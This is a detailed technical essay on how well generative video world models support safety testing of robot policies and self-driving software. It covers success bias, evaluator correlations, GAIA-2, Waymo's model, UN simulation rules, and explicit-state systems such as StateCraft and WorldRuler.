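For the safety tests, the team wanted scenes in which the danger depends on what the robot does. No simulation is necessary to reject an instruction to pour bleach over an electronic device. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore filtered a set of generated scenes and instructions, keeping only those that met three conditions:

- The scene contains a hazard, such as a sharp knife, a hot object or a full glass.
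- Neither the picture nor the instruction is enough on its own to work out what is safe.
- The robot has to resolve something, such as which bottle the user means, where to put it down, how to hold a knife, or how to move near a person.

The Gemini Robotics Team describes two of the dangerous behaviors it found. When the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!", it reached for the block and touched a person's hand beside it. It also closed a laptop as instructed without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team repeated both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

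This shows that the simulator can find real hazards, but not how many it misses. The team reports real trials only of scenes that looked dangerous in the simulator, and such trials can reveal false alarms but not missed hazards. The paper gives more examples on its website, but not the number of scenes tested, the share that revealed a hazard, or the rate of missed hazards or false alarms.

### Which facts did the model have to keep?

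The two repeated cases were also easy tests of state. In the case with the hand, the model had to keep the hand beside the block for a few seconds and then show whether the gripper touched it. The hand was on the table in front of the cameras, although an arm may have covered it in some views. The policy's commands determined where the gripper went, so a model that moved the arm correctly and left everything else in place would have shown the contact.

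For the laptop, the model had to keep the scissors on the keyboard while showing the lid closing. The lid hides the scissors from the overhead view as it comes down, which is also when the damage would occur. But a person can recognize the danger before then, so the video doesn't need to get the hidden part right. If the lid opened again, the model would have to show the scissors still on the keyboard and the screen broken.

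The table applies the same questions to these cases and to three others based on the hazards that the filter looks for.

| Hazard | Fact the model has to keep | Is it in view? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand beside a block | Whether the hand is there, and whether the robot touches it | Mostly |
| Scissors on a laptop | Whether the scissors are still on the keyboard | Until the lid comes down |
| Full glass | Whether the glass is full or has spilled | Usually |
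| Object near the edge of a counter | Whether it is on the counter or the floor | Not after it falls |
| Hot object | Whether it is hot enough to burn | Often not at all |

The cases confirmed in real-world tests are in the easier part of this table. The earlier look-away tests suggest video models would do worse on hazards that develop out of view, and 8 seconds leaves little time for one to develop.

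The simulator can get even visible facts wrong. In one rollout, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one, so the number of objects wasn't conserved. An extra object might distract the policy or cause a false alarm. The opposite error, such as a hand vanishing as the gripper approaches, would hide a hazard. The Gemini Robotics Team doesn't report how often either error occurs.

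### When failures turn into successes

Robot recordings mostly show people completing tasks, so a model trained on them may learn that a gripper that closes near a cup lifts it. This would seriously bias a safety test, because many accidents begin with a slip or a missed grasp.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple result that helps to explain the bias. Suppose the recordings from each starting scene $x$ show only one action, $\pi(x)$. For any model $f(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome from the scene and the action, there is another,

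$$h(x)=f(x,\pi(x)),$$

that ignores the action and fits the recorded outcomes equally well. The training data therefore give the model no reason to learn what a different action would have done. The proof concerns a simplified predictor of success or failure, but the researchers found the same weakness in real models.

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the bias in 12 model configurations. They changed successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or opening the gripper too early, and checked whether the video showed a failure. For the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, the video showed a failure in 48.7% of cases. Further training on one robot's successful demonstrations raised the model's score for completing ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but cut the share of failures shown correctly to 23.1%. The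 14-billion-parameter version showed only 12.8% of failures correctly, both before and after this training.

These figures may exaggerate the bias, because Yang and colleagues assumed that the changed actions would fail. When Xu and colleagues tested similar changes of varying severity in an ordinary simulator, 1,196 of 1,680 attempts at one group of tasks still succeeded. So some of the successes counted as errors in *MiraBench* could have been correct.

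Xu and colleagues' test on a real robot avoids this problem because they ran every changed action and recorded what happened. They used Ctrl-World (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which generates three camera views together. Earlier models that generated a single view sometimes showed an object snapping into the gripper without contact. Ctrl-World's original training data included about 76,000 successful attempts and 19,000 failures, and Guo and colleagues consider the failures crucial. Xu and colleagues adapted the model to their own scene using only successful demonstrations.

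After this adaptation, the model's predictions looked like successes for 65 of 71 real failures to pick up and place a cup. A prediction was scored as a success if its final image was closer to a recording of a real success than to one of a real failure. This scoring is harsher on the model than human judgment. In a smaller set of 15 failures, it classed 13 predictions as successes, while the majority of three human raters classed 8 that way, which is still about half.

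Training on verified failures helped a lot. Xu and colleagues added 90 failed attempts and 24 successful ones to the training data, all made by altering successful demonstrations. On new examples, 10 of 30 failures looked like successes, compared with 27 of 30 for a model given the same amount of extra training on successes only.

But a model can also improve on this measure by predicting failure more often. In one group of simulated tasks, a model that predicts success as a number rated only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but it also rated 99.4% of the real successes as failures. A useful test therefore has to include both successes and failures.

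Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, tried to correct the bias without collecting new failures. They altered recorded robot movements, generated videos of the results and rewarded the model for videos without visible defects. The reward came from a judge model trained on human labels of defects, such as objects that rise after a missed grasp. In 160 test cases, the share of videos with a faulty interaction fell from 48.1% to 6.3%, and the share with faulty objects, including ones that vanish or duplicate, fell from 31.9% to 3.1%. However, the reward for altered movements measures only whether a video looks plausible, so it may not penalize a video that shows a convincing grasp when the cup should have slipped.

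### Optimistic about some policies, pessimistic about others

The Veo simulator predicted too little success, which seems to contradict this evidence. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found both errors in a single model, an early version of a system now called WorldGym. They compared its predictions with results in LIBERO, the set of simulated robot tasks from the WoVR experiments. The model had been trained partly on runs by a policy called OpenVLA. They tested this policy on four groups of tasks, then added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions.

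| Test | Real success (%) | Predicted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 91 | 69 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 72 | 56 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 56 | 28 |
| OpenVLA, Long tasks | 47 | 16 |
| All tasks, least noise | 9 | 50 |
| All tasks, more noise | 6 | 28 |
| All tasks, most noise | 0 | 12 |

The model underestimated the familiar policy's success rate and greatly overestimated those of the noisy policies. Quevedo and colleagues emphasize that it still ranked the three noisy versions correctly. Across those three, the predicted and real success rates have a correlation of 0.96 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of zero, even though the model predicted 50% success for a policy that succeeds 9% of the time.

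The ranking is wrong when we compare the noisy policies with the original. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, OpenVLA actually succeeded 67% of the time, but the model predicted 42%, less than the 50% it predicted for the version with the least noise. These predictions are uncertain enough that the reversal could be chance. Still, this kind of error matters most for safety, because the model predicted more success for a policy whose erratic movements were unlike its training data.

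This may also explain part of the Veo result, since the policies and ordinary scenes there were similar to the simulator's training data, but not all of it, because the predictions were also too low in the changed scenes. By contrast, *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that the evaluation models it used for comparison often overestimated success because they did not penalize poor actions.

### Newer evaluators and higher correlations

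Scores from later systems have reportedly agreed more closely with real results. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight policies in 4,186 generated rollouts of up to 30 seconds each. The policies' scores correlated at 0.989 with RoboArena, a ranking based on real trials in many places.

Jeon and colleagues still found that objects in the generated world sometimes disintegrated or changed shape once the robot touched them. Their 0-to-5 scoring system works around this by giving a run 3 points if the world model fails when the robot makes contact, but only 2 if the robot comes close and never touches the object. This makes sense for comparing skills, because the policy did find the right object. But in a safety test, the destroyed object might be the glass that the robot was about to drop. When the researchers gave credit only for full successes, the correlation fell to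 0.901.

The judge model, GPT-4o, also made errors. In about 100 rollouts, it scored on average around one point higher than humans did, and it sometimes marked a task as completed when almost nothing in the scene had changed. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which evaluates policies on 17 of WorldGym's tasks, found a similar bias when it checked its judge on 48 real recordings, half of them failures. The judge made six errors, all of them failures marked as successes, so it missed a quarter of the failures. A judge with this bias would add to the world model's own tendency to show policies succeeding when they would really fail.

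Jeon and colleagues also edited their starting images to show places such as a nuclear facility, a disaster site and the inside of a spacecraft. The policies' scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with their RoboArena scores. But RoboArena's trials took place in ordinary surroundings, so the result shows only that the policies' ranking hardly changed. We would expect the same result if the policies were robust or if the model changed the scenery without simulating the new dangers.

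Wang and colleagues built the Interactive World Simulator, which they used to test robot policies and people used to record demonstrations. They trained it on about 600 recordings per task of a robot moving objects around, not always completing the task. They then compared four kinds of policy at different stages of training on four tasks, such as hanging a rope in clips and placing a mug on a plate. Simulator scores correlated strongly with real-world scores on all four tasks but were slightly too high on three. The 20 starting positions for each task came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data, so the test shows how well the simulator works in familiar conditions.

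### Why a high correlation can hide errors in rare states

Suppose a simulator is perfect except in one rare situation, such as a hand entering the robot's path. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of a policy's runs that reach this situation, and $s$ its success rate in those runs. The error in the overall success rate is

$$R_{\text{sim}}-R_{\text{real}}=\varepsilon\,(s_{\text{sim}}-s_{\text{real}}).$$

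If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the error can't exceed one percentage point, even if the simulator gets all of these runs wrong. If the policies' real success rates also have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation will be at least 0.998. A simulator that made the hand vanish every time could therefore have a higher correlation than any of the systems above.

More test runs would make the average more precise without revealing the problem. A success score also might not record the danger. The robot that shut the laptop on the scissors had followed its instruction, so the simulated run could count as a success whether the simulator kept the scissors in the scene or made them vanish.

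Testers can instead measure how often a policy does something dangerous. *HazardArena* (2026) did this on a real robot arm, with five groups of staged tasks and 100 trials per condition. After training on safe tasks only, a policy called π0 completed safe instructions in 46.0% of trials and matching hazardous ones in 39.6%. Training it to refuse dangerous requests cut the hazardous completion rate to 0.4%. Running the same policy and scenes in a video model would show how many of the hazardous completions the video model reproduces, but none of the video evaluations above makes this comparison.

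## Self-driving cars: generated scenes controlled by maps, boxes and traffic lights

In the Veo robot tests, the video model received a first image and the robot's movements and had to work out everything else. Developers of self-driving cars can supply much more, including the positions of other road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, so the model has fewer facts to track on its own.

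Whether a drive is safe often depends on discrete facts, such as whether a light is red or green, whether three or four pedestrians are crossing, and whether a child is behind a parked van. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require tests at junctions with and without traffic lights and with different rights of way. In one test for parking facilities, a dummy pedestrian comes out from behind an obstruction at 5 km/h. Right of way can also depend on lasting state. At an American four-way stop, the first car to arrive goes first, but once several cars are waiting, the current view doesn't show which arrived first.

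Developers simulate such scenes because the worst ones are rare. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the US has one crash per 535,000 miles driven and that 0.064% of crashes involve a tree, which works out to about one tree collision per 840 million miles.

### What GAIA-2 receives and what it has to work out

The British company Wayve built GAIA-2 to generate driving video for up to five car cameras at once. As Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *GAIA-2*, it is a diffusion model with 8.4 billion parameters, trained on about 25 million two-second recordings from the UK, the US and Germany. Its main inputs are:

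- the speed of the car and the curvature of its path
- a 3D box for each road user, with its position, size, orientation and type
- categories that describe the scene, such as the weather, speed limit, lanes, crossings, type of junction, and traffic lights and their states

The model can also continue a real recording or redraw part of one, for example to insert another vehicle.

These inputs leave some facts for the model to fill in. The boxes have no identities, so when two pedestrians pass each other, the model has to infer which is which. The model can also add people and cars that have no box, because Wayve randomly left out boxes for road users who were in the training videos. This is useful for producing varied scenes, but a tester who supplies boxes for three pedestrians may get four.

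Traffic lights show the same problem more clearly. Wayve gave GAIA-2 the movements of a car starting from a standstill, without the original video, and the model generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. This is plausible, because cars often set off when the light changes. In a safety test, however, the light must not depend on what the tested car does. If a driving policy set off at red and the model turned the light green to match, the test would miss the hazard. Supplying the light's state should prevent this if the model follows it. But in training, Wayve dropped each input from at least 80% of examples, so the model also learned to generate video without it.

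GAIA-2 also has a short memory. It continues a video from 24 past frames, which cover 0.8 to 1.2 seconds depending on the camera. If a pedestrian stays behind a van for longer than that, the tester generally has to keep supplying the pedestrian's box.

Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025. It has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely* reports that the network that compresses the video has also doubled in size. The larger network could help with small details such as distant lights, since GAIA-2 compresses each patch of 32 by 32 pixels, over eight frames, into 64 numbers. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that Wayve presents the model as a tool for evaluating driving systems. According to EVMagz, Wayve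 trained GAIA-3 on about ten times more data and designed it to generate "what-if" versions of dangerous situations. A what-if test changes one thing in a scene, so it is informative only if the other relevant facts stay the same.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, announced the Waymo World Model on February 6, 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). The model is a version of Genie 3 with further training for driving. It generates both camera video and lidar data, the distance measurements that a car makes with lasers.

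Waymo (2026) describes three ways to control the model. Engineers can specify the car's movements, set the layout of the scene (roads, traffic signals and the behavior of other road users), or write a text prompt. The prompt can change the weather or create a whole scene, such as one with a tornado or an elephant on the road. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would record.

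How much the model has to work out depends on which of these controls engineers use. With a detailed layout, it mainly has to draw road users in the specified positions, but with only a prompt for an elephant, it also has to determine where the elephant is and how it reacts to the car. Genie 3 did badly at updating hidden processes in the look-away tests, but those results may not apply to a version that receives a layout.

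| Fact | Supplied to GAIA-2 | Supplied to the Waymo World Model | Left to the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's movement | Speed and curvature | Driving inputs | The view from each new position |
| Other road users | Boxes without identities | Placement and behavior | Identity and appearance, and anyone not specified |
| Traffic lights | State, as a category | Signal states | The right color on the right light |
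| Road | Lanes, crossings, type of junction | Road layout | Details such as markings and the wording of signs |
| Child behind a van | Only if the tester adds a box | Only if the tester places the child | Whether anyone else is there |

All the inputs in the table are optional.

### Replaying a near-miss

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a parked van at 10 meters per second, and another car follows 15 meters behind the first. A child steps out from behind the van and the self-driving car brakes. The second car brakes just as hard one second later and stops 5 meters behind the first. The developer wants to know how a new version of the driving software would have handled this.

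The tester takes the road layout, the traffic lights and the positions of the other road users from the recording. The new software then drives the car, and the video model generates what the cameras would show from the car's new path. The tester must decide whether the other road users repeat their recorded movements or react to the car's new ones.

Repeating the recording can penalize caution. Say the new software is wary of the van and brakes one second earlier. The car behind still brakes when it did in the recording, which is now two seconds after the first car. With equal braking, the final gap in meters is

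$$15-10\times\text{delay},$$

so it goes from 5 to −5, and the simulation shows a rear-end crash. A real driver with the same one-second reaction time would have stopped 5 meters short.

Letting road users react avoids this false alarm but can hide real hazards. When Wayve had GAIA-2 steer its car into oncoming traffic, the oncoming vehicle in the video swerved out of the way, but some real drivers would react too slowly. If generated drivers nearly always swerve, dangerous software will look safe. Testers can run the scene several times with different reaction times, including no reaction, and report how much the result changes.

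The recording car could not detect the child until she came out from behind the van, so the recording has no position for her before that. If the new software steers farther from the van, its cameras may see behind the van earlier, and the video model has to generate something there. The tester can estimate where she was by extending her path backward. But if a second child stayed behind the van the whole time, the recording has no data on him.

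Waymo points out that scenes reconstructed only from recorded images break down visually when the new route differs too much from the original. Its own model keeps the picture realistic by generating what is missing. In a safety test, this makes missing data harder to notice than a hole in a reconstruction would, because a generated stretch of empty sidewalk looks just like a recorded one.

### Checks against real driving

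Russell and colleagues compared GAIA-2's output with real driving video, using 1,024 generated samples and regions they had kept out of the training data. They measured how closely the generated images and motion resembled real ones overall, and how well the road users in the video matched the boxes. All the measures improved during training. They acknowledge that the model occasionally produces inconsistencies, especially in long or complex scenes.

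The measure for road users comes closest to a test of discrete state. It divides the area where the boxes and the drawn road users overlap by the total area that they cover, separately for each type of road user. Large figures dominate such a score. Suppose four nearby pedestrians cover 1,000 pixels each and a distant child covers 40. If the model leaves out the child and gets everything else right, the score is still

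$$\frac{4000}{4040}=99.0\%.$$

The paper reports no similar measure for traffic lights or signs, and it doesn't compare how driving software performs in generated video and on the road. Waymo's announcement contains demonstrations but no figures. One demonstration starts with a real recording of a Waymo car meeting a vehicle going the wrong way, then switches to generated images. This shows that the model can continue a real scene convincingly, but not how often it gets one wrong. The survey *World Models* calls it an open question how much realistic driving video improves planning, rather than just providing extra training data.

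### What regulators ask of a simulation

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also run track tests and real-world trials, and show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human.

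The rules exist in two versions under separate treaties, and neither automatically applies everywhere. Countries have six months to object to UN Regulation No. 185, according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027, much later than the "roughly one month" UN News reported. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, needs national legislation or rules to take effect. Each country is expected to start this process but may decide against adopting the regulation, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

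Both versions leave the choice of simulator to the manufacturer. An amendment from June, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the earlier draft requires them to state their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. It sets no minimum level of realism, but the quality must be in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators, and so has an interest in strict requirements.

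The existing EU rules also let manufacturers use simulation as evidence for approval, but not as the only evidence. The authority has to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

### Could a video model qualify?

These requirements don't exclude video models, but the design of a video model makes some of them harder to meet. London explains that rFpro validates the weather and lighting, the objects in the scene, and the camera separately. In a video model, one network produces all of these together, so if a pedestrian is missing from the picture, it may not be possible to trace the error to a separate component.

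Because the tester knows what color each light should be and how many pedestrians should be visible, a separate program can check both in the generated video. If 3,000 independent and representative runs contained no wrong light, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in 1,000 would contain one ($0.999^{3000}\approx0.05$). The program would need testing too, since it could miss the same small or distant lights that the video model gets wrong.

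Developers need to check generated scenes with hidden road users against physical tests. UN rules for driver assistance systems include a test in which a dummy cyclist speeds up behind an obstruction and then crosses in front of the car at 15 km/h. The crossing must be timed so that, if the car doesn't brake, the cyclist meets its front within 0.2 meters of the middle. A developer could run this test on a track, recreate it in the video model and compare when the car starts to brake in each.

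Timing would be hard for a model like GAIA-2, which receives one set of boxes for every eight frames. The cyclist travels 1.1 to 1.7 meters in that time, and the model has to fill in the positions between sets. This should be easy at a steady speed but harder if the cyclist brakes suddenly.

Crashes are too rare to be the only basis for comparison, so near-misses would help. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes tests of warning measures that the European Commission presented in October 2026, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. If the same software kept much larger distances in generated traffic than on real roads, the developer would have to explain why.

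Regulators are still working on how to judge such evidence. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in separate UN talks about letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. Japan has also asked for a review of how the new driving rules should treat end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Its concerns include how hard it is to reproduce their behavior or find the cause of an accident. Testing such a system in generated video adds a second network that could cause a failure. To tell which one failed, developers would have to save the generated frames, the supplied boxes and light states, and the random noise used in every run.

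## Genie 4 and StateCraft: keeping the state outside the video model

Developers of self-driving cars can supply the color of a traffic light because they choose it before the run, but no one can specify in advance the state of a door that a robot may open at any moment. To keep such facts outside the video model, a system needs an explicit state, which is a record of the world that it updates as the agent acts. Three systems from October and November 2026 keep such a record, and Genie 4, the best-known new world model, may partly do so too.

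### Genie 4

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Genie 4, Google DeepMind's newest world model, on October 27, 2026. It generates a world with sound in real time from a description or an image. Users can move through the world and type changes as they go, such as new weather or a new character.

Other Google models help run the simulation. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni anchors the simulation's appearance and behavior in the real world, while other Gemini models interpret prompts, plan events and help keep the world coherent. The newsletter Popular AI reports in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026) that Gemini 3.8 Flash processes frames as they arrive, plans the next steps and checks whether they happened.

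In a robotics trial, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 received the steps as text captions while it generated the video. Popular AI describes the result as a humanoid robot playing checkers. A caption can give the next move without giving the state of the board, but the video has to show every other piece where it was. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether the captions included the whole board, and it gives no success rate.

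Another Google demonstration does put part of the state into words. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon steered robot hands in a video generated by Gemini Omni until five scattered Scrabble tiles spelled "ARGON". Over 33 steps, Argon inspected frames from each rollout and wrote the next instruction. Its prompt required it to state which parts of the table become empty after an object moves, probably because the video model might otherwise leave a copy of the object behind.

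Google DeepMind acknowledges that object permanence and visual details can drift in Genie 4, especially in longer runs, after several complex edits or as the user moves. Interaction lasts about a minute, compared with several minutes for Genie 3. Complex interactions between several independent agents also remain difficult to simulate, which limits tests of a robot working near people.

Popular AI reports that viewers have found apparent errors in Genie 4's launch footage. A second castle appears, a square tower becomes round, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet although the prompt specified none. These isolated observations can't show how often Genie 4 makes such errors.

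Google has not published where Genie 4 holds its state. The Gemini models might keep a written record of the world, or the state might exist only in recent frames or in a learned memory. Testers therefore can't assume that adding Gemini prevents the errors that Genie 3 made with hidden processes. Look-away tests on Genie 4 would be informative, especially if testers could also read the text that passes between the models.

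### StateCraft: returning to a folder

Venturoli, Savov and colleagues (2026) published the design of *StateCraft*, a video model of a computer's file manager, where one click can change things that are not on screen. For example, if a user deletes the contents of a folder, those files have to appear in the trash when the user opens it later.

A small language model keeps the record, which lists each folder or dialog window and the items in it. This model never receives the video frames. A separate video model draws the screen. Suppose the user opens a folder called Reports, which contains three files, visits some other folders and then comes back:

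1. On the first visit, the record gains an entry for Reports with its three files, and the video model draws them. The tester has to supply the file names, because no model could guess them.
2. While the user is elsewhere, the frames no longer show the files, but the entry stays in the record.
3. When the user clicks on Reports again, the system works out which item is under the pointer and retrieves its entry. From this entry and the action, the language model predicts what the screen should contain and any changes $\Delta_t$ to the record $M_t$.
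4. The system applies the changes, $M_{t+1}=M_t\oplus\Delta_t$, and the video model draws the next frame from the updated entry, the action and earlier frames.

If the user had deleted a file in the meantime, the record would list it in the trash instead of Reports, and step 4 would draw two files.

Venturoli and colleagues tested memory on 184 such visits, with 32 to 512 actions before the return. They used an image similarity score with a maximum of 1 to compare the folder each model drew on the first visit with the one it drew on the return. StateCraft stayed near 0.9 at every interval. Most of the memory-based models scored 0.5 to 0.6, close to the score of about 0.5 for two unrelated folders. So these models mostly drew a believable folder with the wrong contents.

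In a second test, the researchers compared 300-action runs with recordings of the real file manager. CF++ is the video model inside StateCraft, so comparing the last two rows shows what the record adds.

| Model | Where it keeps the past | Similarity, whole screen | Similarity, text in the main pane |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralOS | Learned memory | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| CF++ alone | Earlier frames | 0.78 | 0.16 |
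| StateCraft | Written record | 0.95 | 0.85 |

NeuralOS looks fairly accurate across the whole screen because most of a file manager's window never changes. But the file names, which contain most of the state, are almost entirely wrong.

The memory test only measures whether the system can restore a state, not whether it can update one, because the folder's contents never changed between visits. In a separate test, the language model predicted 86% of screens correctly, up from 48% before the researchers trained it for this task.

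A correct record also doesn't guarantee a correct picture. When Venturoli and colleagues edited the record directly, the video followed the edit 81% of the time. The rate was highest when a file had changed type while its folder was out of view (98%), but only 48% when they added a new file, so a record that lists four files can still produce a picture with three. Edits also made the rest of the screen less accurate.

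The researchers tried the same idea in simulated apartments, where a switch controls the light in a room out of view. They supplied the record of the light's state themselves, so this experiment tested only the drawing. In two unfamiliar apartments, a classifier scored 0.864 at identifying from the video whether the light should be on, where 0.5 is chance. Without the record, it scored 0.542.

### State World Models: a program determines the outcome

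StateCraft's language model has to learn how actions change the record. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *State World Models*, use written rules instead. Before a run, a coding agent turns a description of the world into a list of facts to track, a list of possible actions and a set of rules. One of the paper's examples is a chest that opens only if the player has the key, which the first frame doesn't show. In simplified form, the rule is:

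```
action: open the chest
  if has_key = yes:  the chest opens
  if has_key = no:   the chest stays locked
```

When the player tries the chest, an ordinary program applies the rule and updates the record before any video is generated. It then writes an instruction describing the outcome, and can add a preview clip made of plain 3D boxes to guide layout and camera movement. An existing video model, MiniMax-H3, draws the event without special training. A vision-language model then examines the finished video and proposes changes to the record, such as a new position for an object. The program accepts a change only if the rules allow it. If the video shows a locked chest opening, the program logs a drawing error and keeps the chest locked in the record.

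To test this, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair have the same first frame and action but differ in a hidden fact, so they should end differently. The table shows how often MiniMax-H3 got both cases right.

| What the video model receives | Both endings right (%) | Both right, and the wrong ending never appears (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, the hidden fact and its consequence | 32 | 0 |
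| The same, plus a description of the final state | 64 | 4 |
| Instructions and first frame from the full system | 92 | 90 |

The prompt included the hidden fact even in the first row, so the model didn't fail for lack of information. In the second row, 53% of individual clips had the right ending but also showed the wrong one at some point. The best of the ten other video models also got 32% of pairs right in the first setup.

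The 92% figure measures how well the system draws an outcome. It doesn't test how well the system tracks outcomes, because the required endings come from the same rules that the program executes and each case involves a single action. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrate episodes of 11 to 29 turns but report no success rate for them.

### WorldRuler: attaching rules to particular objects

A rule about "the gate" is ambiguous if a scene has two gates. *WorldRuler* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each object a lasting identity and, where possible, a 3D position, and attaches the rules to those objects. If a switch opens a gate that is out of view, the gate's record changes at once, and the gate should already be open when it first appears.

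WorldRuler also intervenes inside the video model. At each denoising step, a linear probe reads an object's current attributes $\hat s$ from the part of the latents that depicts it. The system then shifts those latents toward the attributes $s^*$ in the record:

$$a' = a + A^{+}(s^*-\hat s) + \text{a learned adjustment}.$$

Here $a$ stands for the object's features and $A$ for the probe's weights. Without the last term, this is the pseudoinverse injection that worked on the Othello board but failed to move the discs in Rayworld. The learned adjustment, which doesn't affect the probe's reading, is meant to make the appearance and motion fit the new attributes.

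The correction depended on this training. In a set of indoor scenes, objects that had changed off screen looked right when they first appeared in 29.7% of cases with the full method and 12.9% without the correction. When the researchers kept the correction but left out the part of the training that swaps attributes between matched videos, the figure was 6.5%, lower than with no correction at all.

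WorldRuler got both endings right in 94% of the 50 pairs from State World Models, just one pair more than the earlier system, and it could correct a clip up to twice before showing it. The gap was wider in the indoor scenes, which use longer chains of rules. There, the required change appeared on the right object in 58.5% of cases for WorldRuler and 20.7% for State World Models. Zhai and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and trained WorldRuler on similar scenes, which probably gave it an advantage. Even so, WorldRuler scored 29.7% on first appearances, which is low for a system whose record contains the correct answer.

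### How the record of a locked door can go wrong

Suppose a safety test checks whether a robot locks a storeroom after putting bleach inside. The simplest way for the record to fail is to leave out the lock. If it can only list the door as "open" or "shut", it will be the same whether or not the robot locked it. StateCraft and State World Models both fix the types of fact they track before the run, so the lock can't be added later. This is a problem for safety tests, which are partly meant to find hazards that nobody listed in advance. For example, the robot that shut a laptop on a pair of scissors would have passed if the record hadn't tracked objects on the keyboard.

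The lock might follow a rule that turning the key locks the door. If a robot turns the key while the door is still ajar, the bolt slides out and keeps the door from closing. But the rule doesn't check that the door is shut, so the record changes to "locked". Later frames drawn from this record will be consistent with the mistake, so a look-away test won't reveal it. A program also repeats such an error in every run, whereas a language model's errors may vary. WorldRuler reduces one related risk by tracking changes in progress, so that a door that is still opening doesn't count as open.

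The video can also contradict a correct record. For example, a child pushes a door that the record lists as locked, and the video shows it swinging open. A policy that sees only the frames will then react to an open door. In the tests of State World Models, 4% of clips lacked the required ending. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 44% of 20-action runs would have none ($0.96^{20}\approx0.44$). The tester should discard a run with such a conflict or report it separately, because neither the record nor the video gives a valid result.

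Updating the record from the frames prevents some conflicts but can also copy the video's errors into the record. Suppose the key vanishes from the video while the robot's arm covers it, and the vision-language model proposes that the robot no longer has the key. The rules allow a robot to drop things, so the program may accept this change. If it does, the robot can't lock the door, and its policy fails the test even though it would have locked the door in reality.

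The opposite mistake, where the video shows an action succeeding when it should have failed, is more dangerous. Some of WorldRuler's rules take effect only once the frames confirm that an action is complete. If a real key would have missed the keyhole but the video shows it turning, the record will change to "locked". Robot video models often show failed grasps as successes, so confirming actions from the frames could carry the same bias into the record. A log of every correction, with the frames behind it, would at least let the tester find the mistake afterwards.

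### Could a network learn to keep the state itself?

A learned state would avoid the first of these failures, because nobody would have to list the relevant facts in advance. It could also hold things that are hard to write down, such as the shape of a crumpled cloth.

The best evidence for this approach comes from *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026). Its network carries a latent map that shifts as the agent moves, while hidden objects continue along their paths within the map. In 2D and 3D tests with objects moving out of view, it outperformed diffusion models and models with added memory, and it remained stable over hundreds of steps, far beyond the length of its training runs. This shows that a model can update what the camera can't see without a written record. But the method depends on the regular structure of motion, so the result may not carry over to changes that lack it, such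 as a lock that opens only when someone turns the right key.

StateCraft provides some evidence for each side. Small classifiers could tell from the video model's activations whether the screen was changing, and in which of several ways, with scores above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. StateCraft used this signal to skip 40.8% of the calls to the language model with little loss of quality. However, detecting a change as it happens is easier than remembering it for 512 actions. NeuralOS, which has a learned memory and was trained on the same recordings, did badly at remembering changes for that long. But it is only one design, trained on about 2,000 recordings, so a better one might succeed.

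I think the more lasting advantage of a written record for testing is that people can read and change it. To start a test with the door unlocked, a tester changes one entry, and the system supplies that entry again whenever it draws the door. In Rayworld, by contrast, an edit to the network's activations lasted only one frame.

### Why not use a physics simulator?

If a program has to keep the state anyway, a tester could use a conventional physics simulator, which calculates positions, forces and contacts from equations. Its objects don't vanish when the camera turns away, and simple scenes run faster than real time on an ordinary processor. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues used eight data-center GPUs to generate and judge their clips, and each action required a new clip. Venturoli and colleagues generated frames of only 256 by 192 pixels and haven't yet shown that their system saves time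 overall.

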